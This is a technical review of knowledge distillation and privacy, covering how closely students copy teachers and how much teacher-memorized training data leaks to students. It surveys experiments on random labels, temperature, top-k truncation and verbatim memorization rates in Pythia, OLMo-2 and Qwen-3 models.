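A student's behaviour can reveal its transfer set because real students copy their teachers more closely on the inputs they trained on than on others. If training always reproduced the teacher's exact function, whichever inputs the engineers used, the student's behaviour would carry no trace of those inputs. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measured agreement on distillation and test images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With ordinary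 cropping and flipping of the images, students agreed with their teachers almost perfectly on the distillation images, but the best agreement on test images was 84.5%. An attacker with access to both models could take unusually close agreement as a sign that an image was in the transfer set.

Jagielski and colleagues did find that distillation gives the student's own examples little protection. The Pythia experiment measured this kind of leakage too.

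### Why ordinary tests miss memorized inputs

Engineers check imitation on a limited number of inputs, and memorized examples may be rare among them. Two models' accuracies can differ only because of inputs on which their answers differ, so

$$|P_{\text{acc}}(f_S) - P_{\text{acc}}(f_T)| \le \Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big(f_S(x) \ne f_T(x)\big)$$

If a student agrees with its teacher on 99% of test inputs, its test accuracy is within one percentage point of the teacher's. Agreement limits the difference in extraction rate in the same way, but only when it is measured on the beginnings of passages in $D_T$. Agreement on ordinary inputs therefore does not limit how far the extraction rate can change.

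Suppose a teacher gives memorized answers on 20 of a million equally likely inputs. A student that reproduces none of those 20 answers but copies the teacher everywhere else agrees with it on 99.998% of inputs, and their accuracies differ by at most 0.002 percentage points. If an evaluator compares the models on 10,000 of these inputs, chosen at random, there is an 82% chance that the sample includes none of the 20. The evaluator would then see perfect agreement whether the student had copied all the memorized answers or none. The evaluator would need a sample of about 140,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 20.

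A transfer set randomly sampled from ordinary inputs will also usually contain few of the 20, and mistakes on those few barely change the average error that training reduces. The student cannot easily work out the missing answers because, as Feldman argues, models memorize the examples that the rest of the data do not explain. Dankers and Raunak found that the translations with the highest counterfactual memorization scores for the teacher did not stand out among those that their students reproduced. Still, a student can sometimes recover rare memorized answers from the teacher's probabilities on other inputs.

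The argument depends heavily on how engineers choose the inputs. If they reuse the teacher's training data as the transfer set, it contains all the memorized inputs. Anyone who has the teacher's data can also test the student on those inputs directly, instead of relying on a random sample to include them.

Properties that don't depend on memorization can also fail to pass from teacher to student. A student can agree with its teacher on 99% of people and still treat a group that makes up the other 1% entirely differently, so high average agreement doesn't guarantee that fairness carries over. The same is true of any disposition that appears only in rare circumstances.

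### Showing that something is absent

An evaluator can support a claim that a classifier is 90% accurate by testing it on 10,000 random examples, which gives a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. A claim that a model is private is much harder to support, because it means that no attack reveals any person's record. A single successful attack refutes it, even if a thousand others have failed. An attack's average success can also fall while some people get no protection at all, so Jagielski and colleagues judge distillation partly by the examples that it protects least.

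Robustness to deliberate attack is also a worst-case property, like differential privacy. A fully robust model would withstand every small change to its inputs, and a good score on a collection such as AdvGLUE++ shows only that the model withstood the changes in that collection. With unlimited time, though, an evaluator could confirm robustness by trying every permitted change to every input. Examining the model cannot establish differential privacy, even in principle. A record of the model's output on every possible input would still not show what the training procedure would have produced from other data, which is what the privacy guarantee depends on.

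Nissim and colleagues use k-anonymity, an older standard for publishing tables of personal data, to illustrate the danger of judging privacy from the published output. The standard requires each person's identifying details to match those of at least $k-1$ other people in the table. Suppose a hospital has two tables that both meet it, and publishes one if John is HIV-positive and the other if he is not. Anyone who knows how the hospital chooses can then learn his diagnosis from which table it publishes. A developer could likewise reveal a private fact by using it to choose which of two students to release, even if their answers are equally harmless.

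A student therefore has a differential privacy guarantee for its teacher's training data if its own training used those data only through a differentially private teacher, even if it disagrees with that teacher on most inputs. If engineers also train the student on some of the original records without adding noise, it loses the guarantee, however closely its answers match the teacher's.

### How closely students copy their teachers

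A student's imitation of its teacher is often far from perfect, so we need no special explanation when accuracy passes to the student but another property does not. Stanton and colleagues distinguish a student's fidelity, or how well it matches its teacher, from its generalization, or how well it does on new data. They measure fidelity mainly as the share of test inputs on which the two models choose the same label.

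High fidelity is possible on an easy task. A small network trained on 200 handwritten digits was used to teach an identical network with up to several hundred thousand images. With enough images, the student agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test digits. CIFAR-100 was much harder. The best method tested for distilling a group of five networks into one achieved 86% agreement. When the student had the same design as a single, smaller teacher, agreement was about 77%. That teacher was 70.5% accurate, so by the inequality above, the student's accuracy could have been anywhere from about 48% to 93%.

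A student that disagrees with its teacher can still be as accurate, or more so, because the mistakes it avoids can offset the new ones it makes. Stanton and colleagues observe that a student can surpass its teacher only by failing to copy it perfectly. The weak-to-strong criterion, which requires the student to do better than the teacher, therefore requires imperfect imitation.

Two models that are both usually right will usually agree, even if neither has copied the other, so much of the remaining agreement is not evidence of inheritance. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three unrelated models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The least accurate agrees with the most accurate on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one agrees with the most accurate on at least 70%. To allow for this, they trained a second set of students on an independent teacher. These students often agreed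 with the original teacher nearly as well as its own students did.

Agreement was low because training failed to find the solution, even though a student with its teacher's design could have copied it exactly. After 300 passes through the data, the student matched its teacher on 79% of the training images, and after 5,000 passes on 83%. Agreement approached 100% only when the researchers started the student's parameters close to the teacher's final ones. Extra synthetic images raised agreement on test images but made the teacher harder to match on the images used for distillation. Training on random noise or unrelated images made students worse on every measure. Engineers therefore cannot expect to cover a teacher's rare behaviour just by adding arbitrary inputs to the transfer set.

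Later studies also find that students copy their teachers imperfectly, but their findings differ on how much this matters. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds that students with the same design as their teachers never reach 100% agreement with them, but that students with higher agreement gain more from distillation when data are scarce. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds that distillation increases agreement between language models on mathematical and commonsense reasoning, but that a student's agreement with its teacher is only weakly related to its performance. A student's high accuracy is therefore poor evidence that it has copied its teacher closely.

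Some behavioural properties, such as calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right), seem to depend more on fidelity than on accuracy. When Stanton and colleagues distilled groups of networks, the student with the highest fidelity was always the best calibrated, though not always the most accurate. They expect fidelity to be crucial for passing on robustness too. This is plausible, because a student can agree with its teacher on every unaltered input and still fail when someone changes a word. However, the Pythia experiment showed that some robustness can pass on.

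### Differences of kind and of degree

Only two of these differences make privacy a different kind of property from accuracy. First, leakage is a relation between a model and a particular dataset. Training a student creates a new relation between the student and the transfer set, and the teacher's behaviour cannot determine in advance how much of that set the student will leak. Second, differential privacy is a property of a procedure, so comparing the two models' outputs cannot establish that the student has it.

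The other differences are matters of degree. Accuracy, fairness and robustness also pass to the student imperfectly and can fail on inputs that nobody checked. Memorized answers are an extreme case because each may concern a single input, whereas accuracy is an average over all inputs and can stay high despite many local failures. Fairness to a small group and robustness to unusual attacks fall between these extremes, and we should expect them to pass on less reliably than accuracy when the transfer set contains few of the relevant inputs.

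Whether imperfect copying is good or bad also depends on the property. A student that falls short of its teacher's accuracy is usually a disappointment, but one that doesn't inherit its teacher's leakage is an improvement. The people in the teacher's data benefit when memorization does not pass on, even though "privacy did not pass on" sounds like bad news for them.

For those people, though, a student that imitates a private teacher poorly is not a danger. Jagielski and colleagues explain that if a student learned about the teacher's data only through the teacher, the strongest possible attack on the student cannot be stronger than the strongest possible attack on the teacher. They add that training the student might make the information easier to find, so a particular attack could still work better on the student than on the teacher.

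Feldman and Zhang argue that memorizing some rare examples improves accuracy. A student that does not learn what its teacher memorized may therefore protect an unusual patient's record but do worse on the next patient with the same condition.

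## How much a teacher's outputs reveal about what it memorized

A student that learns about private records only through its teacher cannot have more information about them than the teacher has. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, and holds for every student and training method. But the leak can still be large, because the teacher may have memorized a great deal and its outputs may reveal nearly all of it.

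### The data processing inequality

The theorem is about mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity tells us about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains after learning $Y$. If $X$ is a yes-or-no diagnosis with equally likely answers, $H(X)$ is one bit. A model's answer provides one bit of information about $X$ if the model is always right, and none if it guesses at random.

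Now suppose that $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$. Someone who already knows $Y$ learns nothing more about $X$ from $Z$, and forgetting $Y$ cannot reduce their uncertainty. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, turns these two steps into a proof:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y,Z) \ge H(X) - H(X \mid Z) = I(X;Z)$$

In distillation, $X$ is the teacher's training data, $Y$ is the teacher and $Z$ is the student. The inequality applies only if the engineers choose the transfer set independently of the teacher's training data, since otherwise the student can also learn about that data from the inputs in the transfer set.

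A teacher can store a lot of information. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained language models on random data, which contain no patterns to learn, and estimated that GPT-family models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025). At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could hold 450 megabytes. Iurada et al. find that someone who has a model's parameters can recover the entire training set once the parameters outnumber the values in the data (*A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (And Beyond)*, 2026). For a thousand small colour photographs of 3,072 values each, that threshold is about 3.1 million parameters.

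How much of what the teacher memorized reaches the student depends on which outputs the engineers record. If they record only the teacher's chosen class, $m$ answers with $c$ possible classes carry at most $m \log_2 c$ bits, so 10,000 yes-or-no answers carry at most 10,000 bits, however much the teacher has memorized. A soft label can carry much more because it contains a precise number for every class. The inequality allows anything from none to all of what the teacher memorized to reach the student, and only experiments or a more detailed theory can narrow this range.

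### Random labels and a linear teacher

A student that correctly labels a record only the teacher trained on may have picked up what the teacher memorized about that record, or it may have learned the general pattern in the data. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) rule out the second explanation by using random labels, which have no pattern to learn. They train the teacher until it has memorized a set of inputs with these labels, train the student on the teacher's probabilities for some of the inputs, and test it on the rest. Any accuracy above chance must then come from what the teacher memorized.

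In the first example, the inputs are points on a plane, each randomly assigned one of three labels. A student trained on the labels of 60% of the points got about 30% of the others right, which is roughly chance. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for the same points got about 50% right. With 20 classes and a larger network, the student got about 6% right when trained on labels and about 66% when trained on probabilities.

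The first student fails because the labels it receives contain no information about the labels it doesn't receive. In hard distillation, a teacher that has memorized every label perfectly returns the original labels when the engineers query it on those inputs, and each original label was random.

The leak is easiest to follow in two-class logistic regression. The teacher has one weight for each of the $d$ input dimensions, computes a single logit $z = w \cdot x$, and predicts the class from its sign. Two thresholds determine how much the teacher's outputs leak.

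The first is how many random labels the teacher can memorize. Let $C(n,d)$ be the number of ways that such a classifier can label $n$ points in general position. When we add a point, every existing labelling extends in at least one way. It extends in both ways if the boundary between the classes can pass through the new point, and that requirement uses up one dimension. Therefore

$$C(n+1,d) = C(n,d) + C(n,d-1)$$

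Starting from $C(1,d) = 2$ and dividing by all $2^n$ possible labellings gives the probability that the teacher can fit random labels:

$$\Pr(\text{fit}) = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \binom{n-1}{k}$$

This is the probability of getting fewer than $d$ heads in $n-1$ tosses of a fair coin, which is exactly one half when $n = 2d$. With 1,000 dimensions and 1,500 examples, we expect about 750 heads and need fewer than 1,000, so the teacher can almost certainly memorize the labels, but with 2,500 examples it almost certainly cannot. The capacity is therefore about two examples per dimension, a result that Thomas Cover published in 1965. Behrens and Zdeborová measured 1.96 examples per dimension with 1,600 dimensions.

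The second threshold is the number of logits the student needs to solve for the teacher's weights. Each logit gives a linear equation in the $d$ unknown weights, so $d$ independent equations determine them all. If the student receives a fraction $\rho$ of the $n$ examples, it can solve for the weights when $\rho n \ge d$, or $n/d \ge 1/\rho$.

Suppose a teacher with weights 2 and −1 has memorized random labels for the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 3). Its logits are 2, −1 and −1. A student that receives the first two logits can recover both weights and compute the third logit, 2 − 3 = −1. A student that receives only the first two labels can infer that the first weight is positive and the second negative. It cannot determine the third label, because weights of 4 and −1 would produce the same first two labels but make the third positive.

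Suppose a linear teacher with 1,000 weights, one per input dimension, has memorized 1,500 examples. A student given the teacher's logits for 1,200 of them can solve for all the weights and then predict the 300 labels it never saw. With only 750 logits, the student can determine the weights in just 750 of the 1,000 directions, but that can be enough to beat chance. Behrens and Zdeborová found that students with fewer logits than weights could reach 55% or more on the held-out examples when the dataset and the student's share of it were large enough. With 1,600 dimensions and a share of 80%, held-out accuracy reached 99% at 1.26 examples per dimension, close to the 1.25 at which the student has as many logits as weights.

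If the student receives only examples that the teacher memorized, full recovery requires $1/\rho \le n/d \le 2$, so the student must receive at least half of them. But the inputs don't have to come from the teacher's training set. A student could query this teacher on 1,000 random inputs, solve for the weights, and reproduce the memorized labels for all 1,500 records. It would then contain exactly as much information as the teacher, the most that the data processing inequality allows, without having trained on any private records.

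With more classes, the student needs a smaller share of the memorized data. Each example supplies $c$ logits and the teacher has $c \times d$ weights, so the student still needs about $d$ examples. But the teacher's capacity grows roughly in proportion to $c/\log c$ in Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments, so going from 10 classes to 100 would multiply it by about five.

### Temperature and the information in soft labels

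Engineers usually train a student on the teacher's probabilities, computed at some temperature, rather than on its raw logits, and the temperature affects how much the student learns.

Suppose the teacher's logits for one record are 8, 4 and 0, and for another record with the same label they are 8, 0 and 4. At a temperature of 10, the first record's probabilities are 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21, and the second record's have the last two swapped, so a student can easily tell the records apart. At a temperature of 0.1, the first class gets all but about $4 \times 10^{-18}$ of the probability in both cases. In exact arithmetic the soft labels still determine the differences between logits, but rounding may erase numbers this small, and they barely affect training. At a very high temperature, all the probabilities approach equality, which also makes the records hard to tell apart.

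Hinton and colleagues worked out what a high temperature does to training. Let $z_i$ be the student's logits, $v_i$ the teacher's and $N$ the number of classes, and shift each model's logits so that they average zero. When $T$ is large compared with the logits, $e^{z_i/T}$ is approximately $1 + z_i/T$, and the gradient of the training error becomes

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} \approx \frac{1}{NT^2}(z_i - v_i)$$

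Training then pushes each of the student's logits towards the teacher's, so the student in effect solves the equations from the previous example by gradual adjustment. Lower temperatures largely ignore very negative logits. Hinton and colleagues thought this could help, because ordinary training hardly constrains those logits and they may be mostly noise. If the teacher has memorized random labels, those logits can also hold information about other records.

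Behrens and Zdeborová tested the effect of temperature using a task with a real pattern, addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. Such a network first memorizes its training sums and learns the rule only much later, so they stopped training early to get teachers that had memorized the sums without learning to add.

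At a temperature of 10, students of the least trained teacher did better on unseen sums that the teacher had memorized than on sums that were new to both. With enough soft labels, they got all of the memorized sums right. On new sums they only matched the teacher's poor accuracy, although they trained five times as long. At a temperature of 0.1, the choice of teacher made no difference. Given enough examples, the student eventually learned the rule and did better than the teacher on new sums.

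A developer who wants a faithful copy and someone who wants to recover what the teacher memorized therefore both have a reason to raise the temperature. Jagielski and colleagues also found more membership leakage at higher temperatures, though results from other experiments conflict with this.

### Larger networks

The linear teacher might be a special case, since nobody can solve for a neural network's weights with linear equations. Behrens and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment with ReLU networks, a standard design, using one hidden layer of 500 units, 1,000 input dimensions and 100 classes.

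When the teacher had memorized 25,000 random labels, the student's accuracy on held-out examples rose steadily as it trained on a larger share of the data. With 100,000 memorized labels, the student's accuracy on its own training examples at first fell as that share grew. Past a certain share, its accuracy on both training and held-out examples jumped to 100%. In some runs, a similar jump happened partway through training.

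The researchers suggest that the student can fit the soft labels in two ways. It can memorize them one by one, as the teacher memorized the original labels, or it can find weights that reproduce the teacher's whole function. They support this with a control that gives each input the soft label of a different input from the same class, which keeps the class correct but removes everything specific to the input. Just before the jump, the ordinary student was about as accurate on its training examples as a student trained on these swapped labels, which suggests that it was still memorizing. Both solutions leak information about the held-out examples, since even the memorizing student does better than chance on them.

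Making the student smaller did not prevent the leak. With a 500-unit teacher and too little data for full recovery, students smaller than the teacher had the best held-out accuracy, perhaps because they had less capacity to memorize soft labels individually. This is a concern for developers who expect compression to remove what the teacher memorized, although the networks were very small.

The largest model Behrens and Zdeborová tested was GPT-2. They fine-tuned a teacher on 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each randomly assigned one of 1,000 classes, and then trained students on its outputs at a temperature of 20.

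| Share of sequences given to the student | Held-out sequences | Held-out accuracy | Held-out labels recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4,800 | 21% | about 1,020 |
| 50% | 3,000 | 52% | about 1,570 |
| 80% | 1,200 | 65% | about 780 |

Chance accuracy is 0.1%, so a student that guessed would get about five of the 4,800 right. The soft labels for 1,200 sequences revealed the classes of roughly a thousand others. But no GPT-2 student recovered everything, and it is unclear whether one would with more data or different training.

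These students reveal an attribute of a record that the attacker already partly knows. If the sequence were a patient's details and the class a diagnosis, an attacker would need the details to obtain the diagnosis. The experiments do not show that a student can list the patients. Jagielski and colleagues demonstrated a related leak, in which a teacher's outputs on some images reveal whether a different image was in its training data.

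### Truncated and sampled outputs

Most of this information seems to be in the probabilities that the teacher gives to wrong answers. Behrens and Zdeborová removed every example of one class from a student's training data but left that class's probabilities in the soft labels of the remaining examples. The student still recognized most held-out examples of the class, much as Hinton and colleagues' student recognized 3s. When they instead kept the class's examples but set its probability to zero in the soft labels of all other examples, accuracy on the class collapsed. Deleting only the smallest of the 100 probabilities in each soft label did serious damage when the student would otherwise have recovered the teacher.

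This matters for language models because engineers usually keep only the teacher's $k$ most probable tokens at each position. Behrens and Zdeborová suggest that this truncation may stop the student from recovering held-out memories. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) shows how many tokens are needed to recover the full distribution. A language model computes its logits for over 100,000 tokens from an internal state of $d$ numbers. After engineers rescale the $k$ retained probabilities to add up to one, $k-1$ independent ratios remain, and each gives an equation in the $d$ unknowns. Full recovery therefore takes $k = d+1$ tokens. On seven open models, with $d$ between 2,048 and 8,192, reconstruction was essentially exact from that point on. Published distillation studies keep between 10 and 128 tokens, which is 14 to 500 times fewer than full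 recovery requires.

This count does not guarantee privacy, because it covers a single position, and outputs at many positions may together reveal more. Truncation also keeps the teacher's most likely tokens, which will usually include the digits of any phone number the teacher has memorized. Some developers avoid truncation by storing the internal state, which preserves the full distribution. For one 8-billion-parameter model, Khanbayov and Kurban calculate that this takes 8,192 bytes per position, compared with 303,872 for all the logits.

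Truncation also hurts the student's performance. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that keeping only the top 128 tokens raised a student's validation loss by 0.11 nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) notes that when the correct token is rare and falls outside the top $k$, the student never receives it. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* finds that students lose the advantage of learning from less data if they receive only hard labels. The small probabilities that can leak memorized records also help make distillation useful, so a developer cannot expect to discard them without hurting the student's performance.

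Text sampled from the teacher carries less information per token than the full probabilities, but more samples can make up some of the difference. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026), the teacher is a language model with a fixed vector added to its internal state, chosen to make it favour an answer such as "cat". The teacher writes sequences of numbers, and the student is trained to recover the vector from them. The student recovered it almost exactly from a few hundred sequences when given the teacher's full probabilities, but fell well short even after tens of thousands when given only the sampled tokens.

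Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling noise. Each token is a random draw from the teacher's probabilities, and long training amplifies the resulting errors in directions that barely affect the output. New samples from the same prompts helped the student as much as new prompts did, so the original prompts already covered what it needed to know. Releasing only text therefore slows this kind of leak, but someone who collects many samples can average out much of the noise.

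### From random labels to ordinary data

Behrens and Zdeborová present their results as a proof of concept. Their data are artificial, their students mostly share the teacher's design, and every student receives the teacher's probabilities for all classes. They also do not study regularization, which discourages a model from fitting individual examples.

Their random-label teachers have only the labels to learn, whereas real models learn patterns and exceptions together. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses this mixture using training data in which a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are random and the rest follow a rule. A learner with enough spare capacity can fit both, but the amount of regularization that is best for learning the rule can keep it from memorizing some of the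 random labels. The paper does not study distillation, so we don't yet know how much a student would recover from such a teacher. The rule might dominate the soft labels and hide the exceptions, or it might be easy to learn, which would make the exceptions easier to recover.

*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) suggests that facts can be hard to pass from one language model to another, even when the training covers them directly. The study used random lookup tables as facts. After on-policy distillation from a teacher that had learned five extra tables, students correctly answered only 13% of queries about those tables, even though the distillation prompts had used them. Students were much better at learning a new way to combine facts they had already learned, with 79% accuracy on unfamiliar problems.

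The low figure resulted from how the training measured error. Tang and Yang used reverse KL divergence, which weights each token by the student's probability for it. When they switched to forward KL, which uses the teacher's probability, accuracy on the facts improved substantially. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the student gives the correct one a probability of 0.001 while the teacher gives it 0.99. Forward KL then pushes up the correct answer's logit about 86 times as hard as reverse KL does. A developer who switched to forward KL for better accuracy could therefore also increase what the student learns about the teacher's records.

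*Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) examines distillation on ordinary text. The student had already trained on 4 trillion tokens and had learned 67% of the facts about which the teacher was most certain, but only 5% of those about which it was least certain. Most of the facts it had yet to learn were therefore ones the teacher was unsure of. On the least certain facts, distillation pushed the student towards the right answer about half as strongly as ordinary training on the text did, and the student's factual recall suffered. This is consistent with the random-label experiments, where the teacher was certain of what it had memorized. A record that a teacher has memorized firmly is closer to those labels than to the uncertain facts in this study.

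Soft labels may not reveal more than hard labels about training text that a language model reproduces word for word. Borkar and colleagues found that students inherited slightly more memorization through hard distillation than through soft distillation.

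## How to measure how much training text a student repeats

A student that repeats a training passage may have learned it from the teacher. But ordinary text, unlike a set of random labels, can be learned without a teacher, so a baseline model might repeat the passage too. Researchers therefore compare the teacher, the student and the baseline.

### Comparing three models

Borkar and colleagues fine-tune their teacher and baseline on a million 256-token passages from FineWeb, a collection of text from web pages. They then train the student on the same passages, with the teacher's probabilities as its targets. All three are Pythia models, and the student and baseline start from the same pretrained model. The researchers run the 50-token extraction test on each model with every passage.

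Finally, they compare which passages the models repeat. The teacher repeated 3,327 of the million:

| Models that repeat the passage | Passages |
|---|---|
| Teacher, baseline and student | 676 |
| Teacher and baseline only | 696 |
| Teacher and student only | 18 |
| Teacher only | 1,937 |

The student also repeated 12 passages that the teacher did not, which brings its total to 706.

Borkar and colleagues count a passage as inherited only if the student and teacher both repeat it and a baseline model that had no teacher does not. The student repeats 706 passages, and the teacher repeats 694 of them. The baseline repeats 676 of those 694, which leaves 18 inherited passages. Without the baseline, we would conclude that the student got nearly all 706 from its teacher.

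The baseline also shows how much of the drop in memorization is due to the student's smaller size. In the OLMo-2 family, the teacher repeated 8.90% of the passages and the student 0.09%, a reduction of 99%. The baseline repeated 0.40%, so using a smaller model without distillation already reduces repetition by about 96%.

Two baselines trained with different random seeds will memorize slightly different passages. If a student repeats a passage that one baseline happened to miss, the student could seem to have inherited it from the teacher. Borkar and colleagues therefore trained three students and three baselines and pooled the passages that each group repeated. All three baselines repeated 494 passages that none of the students repeated, so noise alone does not explain the differences between the groups.

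"Inherited" has a narrow meaning here, since it excludes the 676 passages that the student shares with the baseline. Unless the student could already complete those passages, it learned them from the teacher's probabilities too, because it never had the real next token as a target. The baseline shows only that a small model trained directly on the data would have memorized them anyway. That comparison is the right one for a hospital choosing between a distilled model and an ordinary small one, but the distinction doesn't matter to a patient whose record is among the 706 passages the student memorized.

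### Rates in three model families

The student repeated less than the baseline in every setting that Borkar and colleagues tried:

| Models and data | Teacher | Baseline | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, FineWeb | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.07% |
| Pythia, Wikitext | 1.75% | 0.21% | 0.10% |
| Pythia, synthetic text | 0.05% | 0.0091% | 0.0012% |
| OLMo-2, FineWeb | 8.90% | 0.40% | 0.09% |
| Qwen-3, FineWeb | 3.45% | 0.86% | 0.26% |
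| Pythia, late pretraining | 1.57% | 0.27% | 0.06% |

The last row comes from a smaller experiment in which a 2.8-billion-parameter student trained on data from near the end of Pythia's pretraining. The student memorized less than the baseline, even though it trained on the data five times and the baseline only once.

The result also holds under measures other than the strict 50-token match. With prompts and continuations of 100 tokens, the main Pythia baseline repeated 630 passages and the student repeated 316. When the researchers counted near matches instead of exact ones, the baseline repeated 1,104 and the student 502.

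How much the student inherits is less clear. Borkar and colleagues report in their introduction that the student recovers 78% of the teacher's advantage in generalization while inheriting only 2% of its memorization, but in their analysis the inherited share is 0.9%. That figure is for Pythia on FineWeb and comes from dividing the 18 inherited passages by the 1,955 that the teacher repeats and the baseline does not.

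The paper gives no calculation for the 2%, but the figure matches its results for Qwen-3. The Qwen-3 student repeats 0.26% of all passages, and about 27% of those are inherited. Inherited passages are therefore 0.07% of all passages, which is 2% of the 3.45% that the teacher repeats. The Qwen-3 student also closes 78% of the gap between baseline and teacher in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, while the Pythia student closes only 19%. So the 2% and the 0.9% probably describe different model families. They also have different denominators, because the 2% is a share of everything the teacher repeats.

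The difference matters more in absolute terms. An inheritance of 0.07% is about 700 passages in a million, compared with 18 for Pythia. Inherited passages made up 3% of the student's repeated text for Pythia on FineWeb, 9% for Pythia on Wikitext, 13% for OLMo-2 and 27% for Qwen-3. The often-quoted figure of 18 of 1,955 therefore comes from the most favourable of the four settings.

These students trained on their teachers' own datasets, which gave them a good opportunity to copy what the teacher had memorized about each passage, so their low rates are more impressive. But the experiment did not test passages that only the teacher trained on, such as patient records that a hospital keeps out of the transfer set. Students usually copy their teachers less closely on inputs outside the transfer set, so we might expect even less repetition there, although Behrens and Zdeborová showed that soft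 labels can reveal random labels the student never received.

### Training on the teacher's text

In hard distillation, the teacher's memorized text goes directly into the student's training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that this also matters to companies whose competitors train on their models' outputs. If a model recites parts of a dataset that was expensive to collect, a competitor can train its student on those parts for free.

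Borkar and colleagues tested this by giving the teacher the first 50 tokens of each passage and having it write the remaining 206, always choosing the most probable next token. They then trained a student on the resulting text. This student repeated about 0.07% of the original passages, the same rate as the soft-distilled student. The soft-distilled student also repeated around 70% of the passages this student repeated.

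However, it inherited 50 passages instead of 18. Even 50 is under 3% of the 1,955 it could have inherited, but these passages matter most for this question because a small model trained directly on the data does not memorize them.

The teacher's prompts were the same 50-token beginnings that the extraction test uses, and the teacher chose its tokens in the same way. It must therefore have written out the correct continuations of all 3,327 passages it had memorized, though Borkar and colleagues do not discuss this. The student trained on those exact continuations but repeated only 723 of them. The baseline trained on the same 3,327 continuations, as part of the original data, and repeated 1,372.

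### Why distillation might reduce memorization

To explain the reduction, Borkar and colleagues examined the 696 passages that the teacher and the baseline repeat but the student does not. For each model, they measured the log-probability of the correct continuation, which shows how confident the model is in it, and the average entropy of the model's predictions, which shows how uncertain it is overall. The entropy at position $t$ is

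$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

where $v$ ranges over all possible tokens and $x_{<t}$ is the text so far. Two models can be equally confident in the correct token and still differ in entropy. Suppose both give it a probability of 0.9. If the first gives the remaining 0.1 to a single alternative, its entropy is about 0.33 nats. If the second spreads the 0.1 evenly over a thousand alternatives, its entropy is about 1.02.

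On these passages, the teacher had low entropy and high confidence in the correct continuation. The baseline was also confident, but its entropy was much higher. Borkar and colleagues call this forced memorization. They argue that the baseline is too small to model the passage well, but ordinary training keeps raising the probability of the one correct token until the baseline memorizes the passage anyway. The student's entropy was as high as the baseline's, but it had low confidence in the correct continuation. They argue that distillation allows this because a student that cannot match the teacher's certainty can learn a flatter prediction instead. On the passages that the student did repeat, it had low entropy, like the teacher.

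The measurements fit this account, but the proposed mechanism has a gap. When a teacher has memorized a passage, it gives nearly all its probability to the original tokens, so training on its probabilities is almost the same as training on the text. Suppose the student gives the correct token a probability of 0.3. Ordinary training raises that token's logit with a gradient of magnitude 1 − 0.3 = 0.70. If the teacher gives the token 0.99, soft distillation at a temperature of 1 raises it with a gradient of magnitude 0.99 − 0.3 = 0.69.

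Temperature may be part of the answer. If the teacher gives the correct token a probability of 0.99 and spreads the rest evenly over a thousand other tokens, Borkar and colleagues' temperature of 2 lowers the student's target for the correct token to 0.24. Most of the target probability is then on wrong tokens, and a small student may fit those at the expense of the exact continuation. This would explain why the student repeated less text at higher temperatures, the reverse of Jagielski and colleagues' result for membership inference.

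Soft targets can't be the whole explanation, because the hard-distilled student didn't have them. It trained with the same loss as the baseline, and on the memorized passages it trained on the same 50 tokens, yet it repeated about half as many passages as the baseline did. The obvious remaining difference is the rest of the data. For most passages, the hard-distilled student trained on the teacher's most probable continuation, which is usually more regular than real web text. Training on more regular text might reduce memorization, but the entropy measurements do not test this.

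Singh (2025), in *From Teacher to Student*, also found that the choice of training loss has a large effect. Singh fine-tuned a GPT-2 teacher on 10,000 instructions with written responses, then measured the share of responses that students of three sizes reproduced exactly:

| Training | 760 million parameters | 340 million | 120 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly on the responses | 52% | 43% | 33% |
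| Soft distillation | 47% | 14% | 10% |
| Hard distillation | 32% | 13% | 13% |
| Reverse KL | 9% | 8% | 6% |

The students trained with reverse KL, the loss that passed on few facts in Tang and Yang's experiments, memorized by far the least. Their answers to new instructions overlapped with the reference answers slightly more than the directly trained models' answers did, so they weren't simply worse models.

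The soft-distilled students may have memorized more partly because their training, as Singh describes it, combined the teacher's probabilities with ordinary training on the original responses. This combination is common in distillation, and it gives the student a second way to memorize the responses.

Singh's conclusion that distillation is an effective privacy-preserving technique is too strong for a study of one small dataset. The study also doesn't make clear whether a match had to cover the whole response or 50 tokens, and its measures give conflicting results for the smallest model. Hard distillation cut that model's exact matches from 33% to 13%, but its responses scored higher for words shared with the training data than the directly trained model's did (0.75 against 0.67). *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, by contrast, finds privacy risks in all six distillation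 methods it tests.

### Predicting what a student will memorize

Borkar and colleagues trained a simple classifier to find the risky passages before the student is trained. It uses four features of each passage: the teacher's perplexity, the baseline's perplexity, the difference between the two models' predictions, and how far a standard compression program can shrink the text. Compressibility was by far the most useful feature on FineWeb. Repetitive text shrinks more, and the student mostly memorized repetitive text.

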